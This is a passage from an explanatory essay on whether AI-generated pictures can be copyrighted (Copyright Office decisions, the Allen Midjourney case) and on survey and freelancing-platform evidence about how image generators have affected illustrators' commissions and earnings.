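| Repaints chosen regions with the model | Depends on the case |
| Starts from their own drawing | The parts of the drawing still perceptible in the output |
| Edits the output by hand | Their changes, if original enough |
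| Arranges outputs with text, as in a comic | The text and the arrangement, but not the individual images |

Some people argued that a user becomes the author of a picture by accepting it. A Christian publishers' association compared someone who keeps prompting to a painter who dabs at a canvas until it looks right, but the Authors Guild compared the same person to someone spinning a roulette wheel. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, pointed out that a shopper who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, isn't its author.

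The Office sided with the skeptics. It said that revising a prompt amounts to "re-rolling" the dice, and that hard work doesn't earn copyright. It accepted that chance can play a part in art, but noted that Pollock chose his colors, layers and movements, while someone who only prompts has no such control over how the picture is made. It considered the user's claim even weaker when the system rewrites the prompt before drawing, as several now do.

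An artist can also start from a drawing. For *Rose Enigma*, Kris Kashtanova gave a model a hand-drawn mask with roses growing from it and a short prompt asking for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the work, but only for the human drawing that viewers could still perceive in it. It refused to register *Suryast*, in which a program had applied the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph, partly because the photograph wasn't clearly visible in the result.

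By this reasoning, the noise level in SDEdit affects an illustrator's rights as well as the layout. At level 200 the output keeps most of the drawing, and at 800 it keeps almost none. A detailed line drawing in ControlNet should give the illustrator a good claim to the lines. Fine-tuning does the most to make a picture look like the illustrator's work, but it might give little or no claim because copyright doesn't protect a style. These are inferences from the Office's examples, since it hasn't ruled on each of these methods.

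Countries differ on which contributions can earn an artist copyright. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a picture made with Stable Diffusion was protected and that the person who made it was the author, citing more than 150 prompts and later adjustments. Japanese guidelines list the amount of instruction, the number of attempts and the selection among outputs as factors to weigh. The Office's report gives those efforts no weight by themselves.

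### 624 prompts

The main American test of these rules concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image Jason Allen made with Midjourney. It won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen later told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, then fixed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with other software. He refused to disclose the prompts, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick.

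The U.S. Copyright Office refused registration because Allen wouldn't disclaim the part that Midjourney had made. In the Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers wrote that he could probably have registered the work with that disclaimer, because his own edits were eligible. So the dispute is over who made the underlying image, and Allen bases his claim to it on his prompts and selection.

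Allen argues that the picture reflects his creative decisions, and that luck has never ruled out copyright. He cites a 1951 case in which a court suggested that an engraver could claim a variation caused by a clap of thunder. The government replies that the case concerned an accident in the engraver's own work. It also argues that nothing suggests Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one, and that he could only accept or reject each image as a whole. This last claim slightly understates his control, because the same filing describes his use of the variations feature, in which the picture he chose shaped the next four.

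A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a machine can't be the author of a work under American law, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision on March 2, 2026 (Mills, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, 2026). People can register work that includes AI material if they claim only their own part, which the Copyright Office says has happened thousands of times. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) suggests that Allen's case may help to settle how much protection a person can get for a picture they generated.

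The law firm McBrayer expected the federal court in Colorado to rule in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending in early July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

Whichever side wins, the ruling may have little bearing on the newest tools. The government's lawyers set aside the models released since early 2025, which let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. Someone who edits a picture of a heron by placing comments on it in ChatGPT influences each new version through the previous one, so the argument about the first 623 prompts wouldn't apply to them. A court would have to decide whether telling a model to lower the beak and tilt the teapot is more like drawing or giving notes to an illustrator.

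## What has happened to illustrators' work

Courts can decide who owns a generated picture, but an illustrator's income depends on what clients order. The argument that image models will remain tools depends on the assumption that clients pay for new compositions. There are now several years of evidence about what clients have done.

Some of the evidence about illustrators' work comes from surveys, which cover recent years and every kind of client, but their results depend on who answers. The rest comes from the records of freelancing and art-sharing websites. These show what people did after the image generators came out, but the main freelancing studies stop in 2023, when the generators were much worse.

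### What British illustrators report

The Association of Illustrators, which has represented British illustrators since 1973, published a survey of 549 of them in autumn 2026. Of these, 46 percent said they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32 percent in 2025. The Beijing News's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) reports these other results:

| What respondents reported | Share |
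| --- | --- |
| Received AI images in a client's brief or mood board | 62% |
| Earned less from illustration than a year earlier | More than half |
| Had a client ask them to copy, alter or redraw an AI image | 36% |
| Faced pressure to accept a lower fee | 31% |
| Had a client ask for faster delivery | 27% |

Among those whose income fell, 22 percent lost more than half of it.

Among respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could say how much, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in the past 12 months, four in ten at least £5,000, and nearly a quarter at least £10,000. The median loss was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000. SmarterArticles gives an average of £9,262 for the 2025 survey. A few illustrators who lose a major client can pull the average well above the median.

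Sixty percent of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalized group had lost work, compared with 36 percent of the rest. The published figures don't show why, but these respondents may be newer to the trade or do more of the low-budget work that clients hand to AI first.

All these numbers come from people who chose to answer. The association asked illustrators to fill in its survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, and to pass it on to colleagues, agents, teachers and graduates. It also wanted to hear from people whom AI hadn't affected, but it said it would use the data for campaigning and in talks with the government, so people who had lost work had more reason to fill in the ten-minute form.

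If illustrators who had lost work were twice as likely to respond as those who hadn't, a true rate of 30 percent would show up as 46 percent in the 2026 survey. The same bias in 2025 would have turned a true rate of 19 percent into 32 percent, so the rise would be real even though both figures were too high. But the bias may have changed. According to SmarterArticles, the 2025 survey went to the association's members during a government consultation on AI and copyright, whereas anyone could pass on the 2026 form.

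Respondents also had to judge why they had lost the work, and clients don't always give a reason when they stop hiring an illustrator. The association itself warns that AI is only one of the pressures on illustrators, along with a weak economy and a long squeeze on creative budgets.

Other surveys have the same weaknesses. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union that includes illustrators, got 787 replies from 12,500 members. According to Publishers Weekly, 26 percent of the illustrators who replied said clients had canceled or redirected commissions because of AI, and 37 percent said AI had reduced their earnings.

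PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) describes a survey that about 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members answered. Although 58 percent had lost work to AI, the respondents' income had risen by 10 percent in a year. Someone can lose work to AI and still have a good year, so the 46 percent figure for illustrators shows how many AI has affected but is little guide to how much income they have lost.

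### Redrawing the client's AI picture

Even illustrators who keep a commission may find that the work has changed. According to The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*, the association found that AI is changing "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out".

When a client's brief includes an AI image and the illustrator has to follow its layout, the illustrator loses the part of the job that most illustrators call "composition". The image may be harmless if it serves only as a reference. Clients have long sent reference pictures, and a generated one may explain what they want better than a paragraph would.

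In the jobs of the 36 percent whom clients had asked to copy, alter or redraw an AI image, the model supplies the structure and the illustrator renders it, which reverses their roles with ControlNet. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026), a report on a Brazilian comics site, adds that comics artists in the survey had both lost jobs to AI and found jobs redrawing or refining AI images.

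The published results don't include the clients' reasons. Some probably need mistakes fixed or a file that a printer can use. Others may want a person to contribute to the picture so that they can claim copyright, though they might not be able to claim much in a faithful copy of an AI image. In each case, the client is paying for human work on a composition that already exists.

Whether such a job is worse than the old kind depends partly on the fee. Suppose an illustrator used to earn £500 for a picture that took 20 hours, and now earns £300 for redrawing a client's AI image in 10. The hourly rate has risen from £25 to £30. But the illustrator now needs five jobs to earn what three used to bring in, and has to find them while other clients are using AI instead of hiring anyone. (The numbers are invented, but a third of respondents did report pressure on fees and a quarter on deadlines.)

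The Malaysian illustrator Ain Moses went through the same change as an employee. After graduating in graphic design in 2025, she worked for a textbook publisher as what she called "a prompt editor", according to *Hired to draw, told to prompt*, a Straits Times report (Azmi, 2026). Her degree course had barely covered AI, and lecturers told students not to use it in their coursework. She said the AI platforms were poor then and she "didn't think it could go this far."

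The reassuring employment figures can miss changes in the work itself, since a job count would have included Moses as an illustrator until she resigned. Along with the rise in creative job postings, Adobe found that creative workers were moving from making first versions to selection, direction and dealing with clients. That could describe an art director's promotion or Moses's prompt editing. Christos Makridis, a researcher at the polling company Gallup, also finds that the early data show an industry beginning to reorganize, with no collapse in artistic work. He may be right about the arts as a whole, but reorganization could still leave fewer people drawing.

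Malaysian government data for 2022 to 2025 also show 1,087 job losses for every 1,000 workers in a group that combines the creative sector with advertising, marketing and public relations, by far the highest rate among the occupations in the study. The number exceeds 1,000 because some people lost more than one job. Azmi also cites the economist Calvin Cheng, who found that job-loss rates were 78 percent higher among graduates in occupations highly exposed to AI. Neither figure is specific to illustrators or shows that AI caused the losses, and unstable jobs were probably common in advertising before 2022.

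### What freelancing sites recorded

Researchers can avoid relying on illustrators' explanations by looking at what happened on freelancing sites after the image generators launched. Demand on these sites goes up and down for many reasons, so the studies compare work that image generators can do with work they can't:

estimated effect = change in image work − change in comparison work

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changes both kinds of work equally, such as a recession. It doesn't remove the effect of cuts to creative budgets if the comparison work isn't creative. It also assumes that the two kinds of work would have followed the same trend without the generators.

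Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people offering design, image editing and art with people in less affected occupations, excluding writers because ChatGPT could have affected their work. After OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022, the image freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent relative to the others, and the gap widened over time.

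The average freelancer in the data earned about $200 a month on Upwork, so 5.2 percent is roughly $10. The study probably understates the damage in one respect, because it includes only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023 and so misses anyone who had given up and closed their account. The data also don't show whether freelancers who lost work on Upwork found it elsewhere.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied 1.2 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large site that they don't name. They found that posts fell by 18.5 percent for graphic design and 15.6 percent for 3D modeling, relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work.

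The summary figures show roughly where these estimates come from. The middle columns give the average logarithm of weekly posts per country, and the last two give each job type's share of all posts in the sample.

| Kind of job | Log posts, before | Log posts, after | Change | Share of posts, before | Share of posts, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 | 8.5% | 8.8% |
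| Audio | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Video | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| 3D modeling | 1.81 | 1.49 | −0.32 | 5.5% | 6.0% |

On a logarithmic scale, the three comparison jobs fell by 0.15 on average and graphic design fell by 0.36. The difference of 0.21 means that graphic design fell by about 19 percent relative to the comparison jobs, close to the published estimate.

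Graphic design's share of all posts rose from 22.2 to 24.3 percent, while the combined share of the three comparison jobs rose from 12.2 to 13.5 percent. The number of graphic design posts for every comparison post therefore fell by only 1 percent, from 1.82 before the generators launched to 1.80 afterward. One likely reason the published estimate shows a larger fall is that it gives each country and week equal weight, so a quiet week in a small country counts as much as a busy one in a large country. Logarithms also work poorly when many weeks have few posts or none. The fall in graphic design was probably real in many countries, but it may have been much smaller than 18 percent for the site as a whole.

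*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) grouped jobs by the skills they required and found practically no change in posts for image work after the first public text-to-image model was released. It suggested that the models of the time weren't powerful enough to affect a wide range of jobs. Its estimate for completed transactions was more negative, so clients may have kept posting jobs but hired less often. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper on freelancing in Kenya, points out that the 2023 study's result contradicts the one by Hui and colleagues, although both studies used Upwork data.

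Freelancers leaving could also explain the gap between a 2 percent fall in jobs and an 18 percent fall in posts. If posts drop from 100 to 82 and the number of freelancers competing for them drops from 100 to 84, each remaining freelancer gets only about 2 percent less work. But the published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* reports more competition among freelancers after the posts fell, so the number of freelancers probably didn't fall as fast as the number of posts.

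All these studies cover the first generators, which drew extra fingers and misspelled text. Some clients seem to have switched to them anyway. Today's systems draw readable text and follow long prompts, so the effects are probably larger now, but nobody can estimate their current size by extrapolating from 2023.

### Which kinds of picture lost buyers

Simple graphic design has done badly by most accounts. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* groups it with translation and basic copywriting as the hardest-hit freelance work, and reports that other freelancers are doing better than ever. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes a similar split found by Teutloff and colleagues. Demand fell most for short jobs that AI can do, such as small writing and translation tasks. In fields where AI assists people, such as machine learning programming,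 demand rose for skilled workers and fell for beginners. The summarized results don't cover illustration, but the fall in demand for beginners fits Hohnstadt's worry about where new illustrators will learn the trade.

Freelancers in poorer countries do a lot of this simple work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of those 11 used AI in their work, seven said it was replacing work, and six said both. Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old graphic designer and video editor, said that AI takes "at most 15 minutes" to make a logo that used to take three to five days, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is, but they make it hard to divide illustrators into those who use AI and those it replaces.

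Pictures that tell a story seem to have held up better, at least for a while. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a website where people post anime- and manga-style art. Among artists who did not take up AI as a main tool, illustrators posted significantly less after a major image generator launched, while comic artists were less affected. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to comics needing a consistent style across panels.

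The researchers found two reasons for the illustrators' decline. Viewers on Pixiv bookmarked illustrations less often than before, which can hurt artists who depend on an audience. The decline was also steeper among illustrators who drew characters that appeared in large numbers of AI pictures, such as those from Pokémon. The illustrators who faced the most AI competition began avoiding tags that were popular with AI users, and drew characters from a wider range of franchises. Posts on Pixiv aren't commissions, so this is evidence about audiences and not directly about clients.

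The comics artists' advantage may not last. Google's newest image model is meant to keep characters consistent, and comics artists in the British survey had already lost work by 2026.

Full-time illustrators' earnings in Britain and the US also seemed to be holding up in 2025. The Daily Cartoonist (2025), covering the State of Illustration survey, reports that their median earnings were rising, while part-timers' earnings were shrinking and more illustrators were taking work outside the field. But the median can rise without anyone earning more if the lowest earners go part-time. For example, if five full-time illustrators earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £40,000, their median is £30,000. If the two who earn least go part-time, the median of the remaining three is £35,000.

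### What clients seem to be paying for

Hui and colleagues tested whether the best image freelancers lost the least work, as they should have if clients mostly paid for novelty. They looked at past jobs, past earnings, the skill level of past jobs, hourly rates, success rates and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. None of these protected freelancers, and those who had earned more beforehand tended to lose more. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) cautions that the losses of high-quality workers weren't always statistically significant. One explanation Hui and colleagues suggest is that the better freelancers charged more and didn't cut their prices when a cheap substitute appeared.

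This is evidence against skill protecting people, but only weak evidence about novelty, because a badge or a high success rate mostly shows that a freelancer delivers what clients ask for. Someone could earn either by producing competent, unsurprising banners for years.

Logos are a better test because a logo should look different from competitors' logos, as should the packaging and mascots that Hohnstadt thinks need a person. Yet Rahman, the designer in Bangladesh, says AI now makes logos in minutes. One designer's remark is weak evidence, but if clients accept those logos, they probably want something that looks professional and don't much care whether it resembles others.

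Restaurants in Singapore make a similar choice about photographs. *Slop or savour* (Lok, 2026), a Straits Times report, describes owners who use AI food pictures because they can launch a campaign in days instead of weeks and spend far less than on a photo shoot. Many customers dislike the pictures and worry that the food won't match them. This supports the illustrator Paul Ryding's claim that audiences care where pictures come from, but the restaurants use them anyway. Experts told Lok that the loss of trust could be worse for higher-end restaurants, so they may have more reason to keep paying people.

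Jobs redrawing AI pictures are the most direct evidence against the premise that clients pay for novelty. A client who asks for a copy of a generated image already has a composition they are content with. They still pay an illustrator, so some human work has kept its value, but they are paying for accuracy, a clean finish or perhaps legal safety. More than a third of the British respondents had received such a request. The figure doesn't show how many of their commissions were like this, because an illustrator who got one such request all year counts the same as one who got nothing else.

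Some work is also protected because models do it badly, whether or not it is original. Azmi describes a Voice Guild Malaysia survey in which voice actors working in English reported that their work had fallen by more than 50 percent. A bilingual voice actor told The Straits Times that the Malay market was still unaffected because the models confuse Malay with Indonesian. A voice-over in Malay is no more original than one in English. The comic artists on Pixiv were in much the same position, and this kind of protection ends when the models improve.

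There could still be a smaller market that pays for novelty. Freelancing sites are a poor place to look for it, because a brand like Hermès is unlikely to find the illustrator for a flagship store's opening through a $200 job post. The same Creative Boom article that quotes Ryding on the best year of his career opens with a letter from an anonymous creative whose enquiries had been dwindling for months, in the worst year for more than a decade. Both experiences could be typical of their part of the trade. To find out whether originality explains the difference, researchers would have to compare the pictures that clients stopped commissioning with the ones they still paid for, but the surveys and platform studies didn't record what the pictures looked like.
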